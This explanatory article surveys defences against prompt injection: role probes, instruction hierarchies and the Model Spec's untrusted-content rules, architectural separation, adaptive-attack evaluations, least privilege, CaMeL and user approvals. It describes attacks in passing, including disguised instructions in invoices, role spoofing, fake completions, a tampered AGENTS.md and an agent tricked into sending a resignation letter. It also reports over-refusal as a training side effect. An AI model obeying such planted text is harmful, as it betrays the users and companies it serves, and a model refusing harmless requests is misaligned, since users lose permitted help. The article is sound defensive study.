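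They then used role probes, the small classifiers that read roles from hidden states, as detectors. They trained the probes on tens of thousands of conversations that contained no attacks. These conversations had genuine role markers but random tokens as messages, so writing style couldn't reveal the sender. In use, the probe scores every token in a tool message, and whether it raises an alarm depends on the highest score, so an attacker can't hide a planted request by surrounding it with harmless text.

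On both models, the probes could catch more than 99% of the attacks without flagging any of the 2,156 clean test runs. They did better than probes trained on realistic attacks, even though those attacks resembled the ones in the test. They still caught every attack that included the line about how to answer.

If the clean runs were a random sample of real use, zero false alarms would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.14%, or 1,400 per million, well below the 1% in the earlier example. But the clean runs were all agent conversations, many of them from the team's own test environment, and the probe might mistake a real chat log in a customer-service file for a user speaking. Edelman and colleagues also calculated the detection rate only from attacks that had fooled the model at least once in eight attempts, which is a sensible choice for a safety check. They don't report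 a test in which an attacker tuned the text to evade the probe.

A company running an open model can install a probe itself, but a customer of a closed model depends on the provider to do so. Anthropic already uses similar probes to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5, according to Edelman and colleagues.

The probes cannot detect an attack that doesn't spoof a role. If the model correctly attributes a request to a web page and follows it anyway, its hidden states contain no attribution error for the probes to detect. A tampered AGENTS.md file, which the agent is meant to follow, could go undetected for the same reason. It is harder to predict whether the probes would catch the supplier's line about capital letters. That line imitates an application setting, but Edelman and colleagues trained their probes to distinguish tool messages from user and assistant messages, and tested them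 on attacks that imitate a user.

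## Can models be trained to rank instructions by their source?

A role probe detects an error after a model has attributed a passage to the wrong source. AI companies also train the model itself to follow an instruction hierarchy, which determines whose instructions prevail when two sources conflict. In the invoice example, the hierarchy should make the assistant follow the employee rather than the supplier.

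Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the idea in 2024. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a later OpenAI study, describe the original order as having three ranks: the system message from the company that provides the model, then the user's message, then the results of tools. OpenAI later added a rank for the developers who build applications on its models, which gives the current order:

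system ≻ developer ≻ user ≻ tool

The symbol ≻ means "takes priority over". OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) illustrates the order with a maths tutor. The developer tells the model to help without giving the answer, and a student asks for just the answer. The model should help the student factor the equation, because the developer ranks above the student.

### A rule for conflicts

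Guo and colleagues also express the hierarchy as a formula. Each role's instructions define a set of acceptable replies. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let *C*₁ to *C*₄ be the sets that satisfy the system, the developer, the user and the tool. Working down from the top, the model narrows the set of replies it may still give:

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ, if at least one reply is in both sets

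*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁, otherwise

A role's instructions therefore count only if some reply can satisfy them together with every higher instruction that already counts.

Suppose the invoice assistant passes its summaries to an accounting program. The developer wants them in JSON, a format programs use to exchange labelled values. The employee would rather have a plain sentence, and the invoice contains the line about capital letters.

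| Role | Instruction | Can a reply satisfy it and everything accepted so far? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Write in English | Yes | Applied |
| Developer | Put the summary in a JSON object | Yes | Applied |
| User | Reply with a plain sentence and no JSON | No | Ignored |
| Tool (the invoice) | Write the summary in capital letters | Yes | Applied |

The assistant produces an English summary in capital letters inside a JSON object. It doesn't follow the employee's request, because that conflicts with the developer's. It follows the supplier's request, even though the supplier ranks below the employee, because that request doesn't conflict with any other.

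Read literally, the formula also discards too many instructions. It puts all of a role's instructions in one set, so if the employee had asked for a plain sentence and for amounts in pounds, the conflict over the sentence would eliminate both requests. Guo and colleagues explain the formula as dropping only the conflicting instructions, which is more sensible.

### Where the rule fails

A fraudster can exploit the gap that lets the line about capital letters through. An agent that manages a mailbox probably has no instruction against sending invoices to the accounts department, so the formula alone would also allow the hidden request in the fake invoices that Sublime Security reported.

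A developer can close this gap with a general instruction not to obey anything in a tool result. Every planted instruction then conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction. In the formula, this sets *C*₄ equal to *B*₀, so the contents of a tool result never rule out any reply. But people sometimes want a model to follow instructions it finds in a file, as coding agents do with AGENTS.md.

The rule also fails when the model gets an instruction's source wrong. Suppose the employee asks for ordinary capitalisation and the developer has given no instruction about it. If the model attributes the supplier's line to the invoice, it considers the line last, finds that it conflicts with the employee's request, and ignores it. If the model mistakes the line for part of the developer's message, it considers the line before the employee's request and ignores the request instead, even though it has ranked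 the roles correctly.

### Untrusted content in OpenAI's Model Spec

On paper, OpenAI has closed the gap for planted requests that conflict with nothing. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The version of October 2025 has these levels of authority, from highest to lowest:

| Level | What belongs there |
|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Spec that no message can override |
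| System | OpenAI's system messages, and rules that only OpenAI can change |
| Developer | Instructions from the application's developer |
| User | Instructions from the person using the application |
| Guideline | Defaults that the context can override |
| No authority | Tool results, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted text, images and attachments in any message |

A model should treat an instruction at the bottom level as information and not act on it. The supplier's PDF and a photograph of the invoice both belong at that level, even if the employee attached them.

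OpenAI counts text as quoted if it is in quotation marks, in a block marked as untrusted, or in JSON, XML or YAML. Many programs keep their settings in YAML, which consists largely of labels followed by values. Under this rule, text that looks like a settings file should have less authority because of its form, the opposite of what an attacker hopes for. The rule can only work if the model applies it even when the text resembles a message from the developer.

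OpenAI strongly advises developers to put untrusted text in one of these formats, because otherwise it can be "extremely difficult" for a model to distinguish the text from the developer's instructions. If a user pastes an article into a message without marking it, the model should try to work out where the article begins and ends and treat it as quoted. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a summary of productivity tips, and the pasted text ends with a request to search the user's email for private data. The model should write the summary and ask whether the user wants the search. This depends on the model detecting a change of author within a single message, which is hard if the attacker has imitated the user's style.

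Users and developers can also give quoted text some authority. In an example from OpenAI, the developer of a shop's assistant quotes a customer's preferences and asks the model to adapt its style to them. The model should use the customer's preferred closing phrase but refuse the request for free shipping in the same text. OpenAI clarified in October 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*, that relevant tool results can have implicit authority when this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. A coding agent should therefore normally follow an AGENTS.md file. If an instruction might be intended but could cause serious side effects, the agent should ask first.

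OpenAI notes that an AGENTS.md file in the current project folder is probably more trustworthy than a stray text file in a downloads folder. The malicious file that Forever Security reported was named AGENTS.md but was in an untrusted location. OpenAI's comparison doesn't establish whether a model should trust such a file, though its advice to ask before a risky action would have covered installing a package.

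OpenAI has revised the Spec since then. Its summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 updates mention no change to the rules on untrusted content. On 29 October 2026 it announced a larger revision, organised around five values, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision includes an updated order of authority and a new passage on how a model should use context such as earlier conversations. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the old and new texts "philosophically and practically similar". The treatment of untrusted content is therefore probably much the same, though details may differ.

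OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 version of the Spec that its models did not yet fully follow it. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested this with 596 short conversations covering the whole document. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87% and GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, the highest score of any model tested. GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader, so it may have favoured its own answers, although the team had checked its grading instructions against human judgements. The results are weak evidence about disguised instructions, because the conversations were simple, everyday text exchanges without images or attempts to trick the model.

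### Training on simple conflicts

A written ranking has an effect only if training makes the model follow it. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to put developers' instructions above users', but the models often failed to do so in the WhoWins tests.

The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Guo and colleagues identify three ways this can go wrong when teaching a model to rank sources. A low score on a difficult task may mean that the model couldn't do the task, not that it followed the wrong source. Scores given by another language model contain mistakes. And if most of the tasks involve keeping a secret, a model can score well by refusing everything that mentions one.

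In one example of a scoring mistake, a system message told a model to label the mood of a text with one of three lowercase words, and a lower-ranking message asked for a capital first letter. The model correctly used lowercase, but the language model acting as judge scored the result as a win for the attacker.

IH-Challenge, a set of training tasks, avoids these problems by keeping the tasks easy and scoring replies with short programs. Each task has an instruction from a higher-ranking role, a space for a message from a lower-ranking role, and a program that checks whether the reply follows the higher-ranking instruction.

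| Kind of task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Single rule | Keep one rule, such as replying in JSON or never using a banned word |
| Several rules | Keep two to six such rules at once |
| Dependent on the input | Find something in a message, such as a city, and report it in a strict format |
| Against over-refusal | Answer a harmless request that looks forbidden |

A separate attacker model, without safety restrictions, writes messages to fill the space. It tests them on the current version of the model being trained, checks which ones make that model break the rule, and revises them within a fixed budget. The attacker doesn't change, but its messages get harder to resist because the model it attacks is improving. Guo and colleagues also mixed in ordinary tasks, such as writing and tool use, so that the model would not lose those skills.

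The tasks against over-refusal were essential. Without them, average robustness (the share of cases in which the model obeyed the higher-ranking instruction) rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%. But the score for answering harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness in a separate safety test fell from 77.3% to 61.3%, losses that measuring robustness alone would have missed.

### How much the training helped

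Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R. The first five rows of the table report robustness, and the last two report general quality.

| Test | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 tests of the hierarchy | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Developer against user | 83% | 95% |
| System against developer | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
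| CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 88% | 91% |
| Share of chats preferred to those of an older model, o1 | 71% | 66% |
| Score for users' preferences on style | 46% | 40% |

The average of 16 includes tests built from the same kinds of task as the training. The improvement carries over to new tasks, including some that only a language model could grade, but it is smaller. On 12 tests of the hierarchy from other sources, which Guo and colleagues report separately, the mean rises from 88.9% to 94.8%, a gain of about six points instead of ten.

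The perfect score on the internal injection test also calls for some caution, because the test shows only that the model now resists a fixed set of attacks, not how it would handle new ones. On CyberSecEval 2, the gain was only three points, from a much higher starting level. In the training tasks that the study prints as examples, the attack is in a user message, whereas in an indirect injection it arrives in a tool result. The gains on tool results therefore suggest that the model learned something more general than how to resist pushy users.

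One of the held-out tests inserts a fake system message that gives authority to the attacker, and Guo and colleagues report a significant improvement on it. In their published example, however, the fake message uses ordinary headings and numbered priorities to claim authority, rather than copying the format that separates a model's real messages. Edelman and colleagues found that training against one kind of spoofing gave little protection against another, so the improvement may not extend to fake messages that copy that format. Guo and colleagues don't report testing that kind of role spoofing, and their tasks are all in text.

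The training did not reduce GPT-5-Mini's scores in science or mathematics. Chat quality scores fell by five and six points, which a company would have to weigh against the gain in security. Chat quality matters little in a tool that reads invoices, but a general chatbot might lose users.

### Attackers who adapt

The most informative test used people who could keep revising their attacks. Guo and colleagues recruited 127 remote workers across the United States and paid a bonus, usually $510, to whoever broke a particular combination of model and task.

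| Model | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Tasks in which the attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 33 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R | 265 | 52 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R with an output monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% |

The training cut the success rate by about two thirds, even though people tried harder against the trained model. The output monitor, a second copy of the model, reads the conversation and judges whether the reply respected the hierarchy. Its additional benefit is less certain, because it corresponds to roughly 19 successes instead of 31, which could be due to chance, and people also made fewer attempts against the monitored version.

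Guo and colleagues then trained a version of GPT-5 without safety restrictions as an attacker, rewarding it for making GPT-5-Mini-R break the rules. They kept GPT-5-Mini-R fixed. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but it kept improving throughout its training. Adding the output monitor slowed it down on all three kinds of task they tried. A model that withstands known attacks can therefore still fail against an attacker with enough attempts.

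The monitor was more useful against this attacker than against fixed attacks. Guo and colleagues also tested several additions, such as repeating the higher instruction after the untrusted text or having a second model rewrite the reply. Some of these made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust with a small loss of quality. On GPT-5-Mini-R they added little robustness and reduced quality more, and some reduced robustness as well as quality. Extra layers don't always help, so a company should test the combination it intends to use.

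The study ends by asking what would happen if attacker and defender trained at the same time. In July 2026 OpenAI presented GPT-Red, an automated attacker trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing with one another. *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that OpenAI uses the attacker to find weaknesses before wide release and to make its models more robust. OpenAI also noted that its latest models had already reached the top of commonly used robustness tests. Those tests therefore no longer distinguish a good defence from a very good one.

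### Marking the source inside the model

None of this training changes the input format, so only the marker at the start of a message shows its source. Several research teams have tried to make the source harder to mistake by changing the format or the model.

| Design | How it separates the sources | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Software puts instructions and data in separate channels, and the model learns to follow only the first | Input software and training |
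| SecAlign | The model learns to prefer answers to the real task over answers to the planted one | Training |
| Role embeddings | Every token carries a mark for its role | The model's input layer and training |
| ASIDE | A rotation separates the number lists of data tokens from those of instructions | The model's input layer and training |
| Separate streams | Each role's text enters through its own column | Input format, attention and training |

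*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes StruQ and SecAlign in these terms. The two are closest to ordinary training, and both still depend on the model learning what the separation means. Tests of both included faked completions, a simple way of imitating a boundary in which planted text mimics a finished answer followed by a new instruction, much like the trick Brian Mastenbrook used on GPT-3 in 2022. Neither was tested against the role spoofing that fooled the leading models of 2026. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that attackers can still trick models fine-tuned to recognise separators into following planted instructions.

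*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* also mentions a method that needs no retraining. Polymorphic Prompt Assembling changes the separators around untrusted text from one prompt to the next, so an attacker can't predict which ones to copy. This should defeat attacks that rely on exact copies, but the attacks by Edelman and colleagues worked without copying the real markers exactly.

Role embeddings, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, put the mark on every token. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The method learns one extra list for each role and adds it:

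*x*ₜ = *E*(tokenₜ) + *r*(roleₜ)

Here *E* looks up the usual list for the token at position *t*, and *r* looks up the list for its role. Every token of the invoice gets the tool's list, including the tokens of any fake boundary the supplier typed. The supplier can choose the first term but not the second, because the application's software sets the role. ASIDE, by Zverev and colleagues, marks the tokens in a similar way but uses a fixed rotation instead of adding learned numbers.

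This makes the correct source available at every position, so the model no longer has to look back for the last genuine marker, but it may still not use that information. Ye and colleagues found that ordinary role labels already affect a model's hidden states, but that writing style outweighs them. A mark on every token may have a stronger effect than a label at the start of the message, but only training and testing can show whether it is enough to outweigh style.

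*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in one shared space without an enforced separation. The theorem would still allow a very useful defence, such as one that cut successful attacks from one in three to one in a thousand.

### Separate streams

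The most thorough redesign, described in *Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026), replaces the single sequence with a separate stream for each role, like columns in a table. The model processes one row at each step, reading one token from each input stream and writing one token in each output stream. Each token can draw on everything in earlier rows, in any column. As in role embeddings, a learned mark for the stream is added to every token. Because each token's column already identifies its role, the format needs no markers between messages, and an attacker has no real boundary marker to copy.

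Su and colleagues tested whether this improves security by training two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, on the same conversations in both formats. They started from versions without instruction or safety training and included no attacks in the training data, so any difference should come from the format. The table shows attack success rates.

| Test | Model | Single stream | Separate streams |
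|---|---|---|---|
| TensorTrust (direct attacks) | Qwen2.5-7B | 75.6% | 54.8% |
| TensorTrust (direct attacks) | Qwen3-4B | 74.6% | 47.1% |
| Gandalf (direct attacks on one secret) | Qwen2.5-7B | 97.6% | 96.2% |
| Gandalf (direct attacks on one secret) | Qwen3-4B | 98.8% | 95.7% |
| StruQ-ID (indirect attacks) | Qwen2.5-7B | 76.0% | 42.2% |
| StruQ-ID (indirect attacks) | Qwen3-4B | 80.7% | 41.9% |

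Separate streams nearly halved the success rate of the indirect attacks without any training against them, and the models followed ordinary instructions about as well as before or better. But about four in ten of those attacks still worked, and the new format made almost no difference on Gandalf. The results support the claim that the format makes a ranking of privileges easier to learn. They give less support to Su and colleagues' stronger conclusion that the streams give a model a built-in ranking. Every stream can still influence every other, and the team leaves one-way connections, which would enforce a separation, to future work.

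The tests also don't match the invoice case. Su and colleagues used one stream each for the system prompt, the user's input and the assistant's reply, and put the attack in the user's stream. An invoice in that stream would sit alongside the employee's request, with nothing in the format to separate them. A separate stream for documents would solve this, and one of the paper's illustrations includes one, but the security tests did not. The overall rates don't show how the models responded to imitated message boundaries. A model that learned from ordinary web text before this training might still react to text that looks like a new message.

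A small company can't add such a design to a commercial assistant. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) notes that StruQ requires retraining the model and changing its interface, which may be difficult for customers who reach a model only through its maker's API. The same applies to role embeddings, ASIDE and separate streams. The makers of the large models would have to adopt these designs, and the published tests used much smaller models than the ones those companies sell.

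The teams tested all five designs on text, so none has been shown to work on images. A designer could mark the parts of a photograph as coming from a tool, or give images their own stream. That might be enough for the supplier's photograph, because everything in it comes from the supplier. A screenshot is harder because it can show the employee's own notes next to a stranger's email and an advertisement, and one mark for the whole image would give them all the same source. Under OpenAI's rule that images have no authority by default, the model doesn't have to separate these sources, but it does have to recognise that words on the screen are never orders, even when they look exactly like something the employee would type.

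## What limits the harm when a disguised instruction gets through?

Training and filters make a model less likely to obey a disguised instruction, but published tests often underestimate the remaining risk. A company can also limit what a misled model can do, on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

### Why a fixed test can mislead

In a fixed test, researchers try a defence against attacks written in advance. The defence can score well by detecting something those attacks share, such as a stock phrase, but a real attacker would change it after a failed attempt.

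Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapted to them. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The attack success rate against Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, rose from as low as 1% on a fixed test to above 95%, and the rate against a successor to SecAlign rose from 2% to 96%. Against StruQ, which trains a model to ignore instructions in data, the attacks succeeded in every case tested. Most attacks on the training-based defences worked by impersonating system messages.

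The team also ran a competition with more than 500 people, who together succeeded in every scenario. An automated attack had a success rate of only 69% on a selection of those scenarios.

These rates show that the original figures were poor evidence of resistance to a determined attacker. They don't predict how often a fraudster's email will work, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and sometimes information an outsider wouldn't have, such as a detector's confidence score.

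In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences on five models against a weaker and more realistic attacker, who doesn't know which defence is in place and learns only whether an attempt worked. A language model revised each attack just six times. The table shows some of the attack success rates on GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (filter) | 0.0% | 28.0% |
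| DataFilter (filter) | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT (limits the agent's actions) | 2.6% | 6.4% |

A low attack success rate on a fixed test can also come from the model instead of the defence. The fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence added to that model would have looked excellent.

### Giving the model less power

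David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that somebody tricks into using its privileges for them. Developers can usually repair such a program, but David C argues that a language model will always be confusable. Developers should therefore plan for the worst an attacker could do with the model's tools.

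David C recommends that when a model processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While reading the supplier's invoice, the assistant could do only what the supplier is allowed to do, which doesn't include reading the company's mail or changing payment details.

Giving a program only the permissions its task requires, a principle called least privilege, limits the harm a disguised instruction can do. An assistant that summarises invoices doesn't need a payment tool, and without one, no instruction can make it pay anyone. For agents with more varied work, a system called Progent sets permissions for each task and checks every tool call against them. The check happens outside the model, so an attacker can't get past it just by persuading the model.

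In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent with the small model Qwen2.5-7B. It cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to get past Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time, though the team accepts that this may only mean the attack was weak. The team also builds security tools based on this approach. Ma and colleagues' adaptive attack succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 52.4% with no defence.

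The two teams disagree more about how much Progent reduces task completion. In Narisetty and colleagues' test, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%, whereas Ma and colleagues measured a loss of at most seven percentage points with no attack present. Progent uses a language model to write its permissions, and Narisetty and colleagues used the same small model for this, which may explain some of the difference.

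The risk also depends on how much users leave for the model to decide. Ma and colleagues sorted requests into those that state everything, those that leave details to a file (such as paying the bill in it), and those that leave even the choice of action open (such as doing everything on a to-do list). With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded 87.5% of the time on the open-ended requests and 64% and 43% on the other two kinds. PIGuard did not remove this gap, letting through 54% of adaptive attacks on open-ended requests and 17% on fully stated ones.

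Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, which all limit the agent's actions, kept attack success at or below 11% for every kind of request. Ma and several colleagues also developed ROPE, so they had a stake in its result.

### CaMeL and the invoice

An assistant that pays invoices needs a payment tool, so limiting its tools can't by itself stop it from paying the wrong account. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed a more selective design, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

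Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that CaMeL builds on a two-model pattern he had proposed two years earlier. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted content so that the privileged model never sees it. An attacker could still change the information that the quarantined model extracted, such as the address an email should go to, so CaMeL also tracks where each piece of information came from.

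Willison's example is an email to a colleague, but the same steps work for an invoice. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to pay the supplier's invoice when it is due.

1. The privileged model receives the employee's request but not the invoice. It writes a short program that opens the file, finds the amount, due date and account number, and schedules the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program line by line. It opens the invoice and labels the text as untrusted.
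3. The program asks the quarantined model for the three values in fixed formats. This model reads the whole invoice and may fall for an instruction in it, but it can only return an amount, a date and an account number.
4. The interpreter labels all three values as untrusted too, because they came from the invoice.
5. Before paying, the interpreter applies a rule set by the company, for example that money may go only to accounts in its own supplier records. If the account number isn't there, the interpreter stops and asks the employee.

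Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the general rule for such labels. If a program works out *z* from *x* and *y*, then

label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*)

With only two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), ⊔ means taking the less trusted one, so T ⊔ U = U. A payment reminder that combines the employee's request with the invoice is therefore untrusted. The labels depend on where text came from, not what it looks like, so the supplier can't make a line trusted by making it resemble a system message.

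The protection still depends on what the supplier plants.

| Planted in the invoice | Result with the program and rule above |
|---|---|
| An instruction to forward the company's mail | No mail leaves, because the program has no such step |
| A different account number | The payment stops until the employee approves it |
| A higher amount or an earlier due date | The payment goes ahead |
| The line about capital letters | No effect, because the program asks only for numbers and a date |

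The company could catch the higher amount with another rule, such as one that checks each invoice against the original order. The line about capital letters fails only because this program takes no free text from the quarantined model. If the employee had asked for a written summary, the model could have written it in capitals without breaking any rule.

### What the protection costs

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded.

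Later studies found larger losses. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences that Ma and colleagues tested, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL completed half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policy checks on as with them off. Without the checks, the program still follows a fixed plan, but nothing stops a payment to the attacker's account.

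Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to designs like CaMeL. Researchers count a task as failed if a rule blocks an action, even if the user could have approved it, but let the undefended agent take any action without asking. Many products already ask before important actions, so some of the failed tasks would need only the user's approval. The objection is reasonable, but it means the drawback of these designs depends on how often users have to answer questions.

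Some designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks in exchange for security, according to a paper quoted in Willison's (2025) *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Somebody also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. Willison finds such rules hard to think through even after two decades in application security, and he is nervous about leaving them to ordinary users.

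### Successors to CaMeL

CaMeL came without a mathematical proof that its tracking works, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in the tracking. For example, a program might change a value only if a bank balance is above some limit. CaMeL labels the value as secret if the program changes it but not if the program doesn't, even though the unchanged value also reveals something about the balance.

LLMbda has a computer-checked proof that covers every program written in it. Roughly, the proof shows that data with a restricted label can't influence results it isn't supposed to reach, except by affecting whether the program finishes or through exceptions the programmer explicitly writes in. On the banking tasks, an LLMbda agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and was about as useful as CaMeL without its policy checks. That is a better balance of security and usefulness than CaMeL offers, though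 only on one group of tasks. The proof also doesn't guarantee that a company has labelled its data correctly or chosen sensible rules.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally analyses a similar arrangement, in which a monitor allows only the tool calls planned before the model reads any untrusted content.

A fixed plan is harder to make for a computer-use agent, which normally looks at the screen before deciding where to click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model plan in advance for many possible screens. Its plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with four for AgentDojo tasks. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

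An attacker can't add a step to such a plan but can influence which branch the agent takes. In one of the team's attacks, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The plan included closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the fake one and landed on the attacker's website. A rule like the one for payments would be hard to write here, because a click at a given position can have any effect. Foerster and colleagues therefore expect any defence against this kind of deception to fail sometimes.

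### Asking the user

When a rule blocks an action, these systems usually ask the user to approve it, which helps only if the user reads the request.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the requests from its coding agent. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

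An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used the result to justify making that check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. The experiment doesn't show how often the automated check would block a safe command. But these limitations don't easily explain the decline over a session, which suggests that an employee who approves payments all day is more likely to miss a harmful request than one who reviews a single request.

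Asking fewer and broader questions may help. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests, though some probably rejected plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Kolluri and colleagues let an agent ask the user to vouch for a piece of data once, so that the user doesn't have to approve each action based on it. If an email lists ten tasks, the user answers one question instead of ten. An earlier system needed up to 1.9 times as many approvals as their agent, which also tries to plan around the rules. They measured this without attacks and assumed the user would always say yes.

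Vouching for a whole document is risky when it contains text the user can't see. An employee who approves an invoice after reading the printed page would also be approving any instruction hidden in the file, and the assistant would then trust that instruction for the rest of the task.

### Harm without a forbidden action

A rule about tool calls can't stop a false summary, because writing one requires no tool call. CaMeL's designers explicitly excluded this problem from its goals, as Narisetty and colleagues point out. In the invoice email that Barracuda described, the hidden instruction was only to add a task to the summary. An assistant without tools could do that, and the employee would then change the supplier's payment details.

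The contract that shows 60 days on the page and 14 in the extracted text is a similar case. The assistant returns a date in the right format and puts it in the calendar, as the manager asked. Labelling the date as untrusted would help only if somebody compared it with the page.

The labels can also be wrong. These systems normally label whatever the user types as trusted, so if the employee pastes an invoice's text into the request, the supplier's words get a trusted label too. A tampered AGENTS.md file could get one in the same way if the system treats project files as the user's own.

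### Can the problem be solved in the model?

David C thinks a complete solution may never come, and warns that the comparison with SQL injection gives developers false hope. Parameterised queries removed the cause of SQL injection, but David C sees no equivalent for language models, and says a company that can't tolerate the remaining risk may have to do without a language model for the task. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on unprotected databases, and David C fears companies are now repeating the mistake with language models.

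Narisetty and colleagues find the same comparison encouraging, because structure outside the attacker's reach eventually worked where detection had failed. They see systems like Progent and CaMeL as examples of such structure. In practice, they and David C give similar advice, which is to have ordinary software limit what the model can do. But CaMeL is not quite equivalent to a parameterised query, because its quarantined model can still obey instructions in the invoice, and the design only limits the consequences.

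OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) also says that a complete solution is unlikely and firm guarantees are difficult, comparing the problem to online scams. In a test it describes, a user asked the browser agent for an out-of-office reply, but the agent followed a planted email and sent the user's boss a resignation letter. OpenAI trained the agent against such attacks but still advises users to check confirmation requests and avoid giving agents overly broad instructions. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the most effective real attacks increasingly resembled social engineering. Recognising suspicious formats may therefore become less useful.

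Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" in November 2025, but says it wants agents to handle valuable tasks without significant risk from it. In July 2026, after Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in a set of browser tests, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggested that Anthropic might have reached that goal. According to The Decoder, Anthropic itself claimed only that the model was nearly immune in Anthropic's own software.

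An outside test that Anthropic commissioned gives some support to the optimists. Attacks on its three newest models succeeded in 0.09% of attempts on average without the automated check and never with it, so most of the resistance came from the models. However, the testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to the new ones. Edelman and colleagues' role spoofing worked on Opus 5, and the automated attacker in IH-Challenge kept improving against a model trained to resist it. Anthropic says that the automated check doesn't eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

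Much of the disagreement is about what would count as a solution. Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. Even at a success rate of 0.09%, about nine of every 10,000 similar attempts would work. That would hardly matter if each one only made the model write a summary in capital letters, but it could if each one sent a payment to a fraudster. A rule limiting payments to approved accounts would stop those payments even if the model treated the whole invoice as genuine. A rule like that would not correct a false payment date, so the company would still depend on the model or a person to catch the error.
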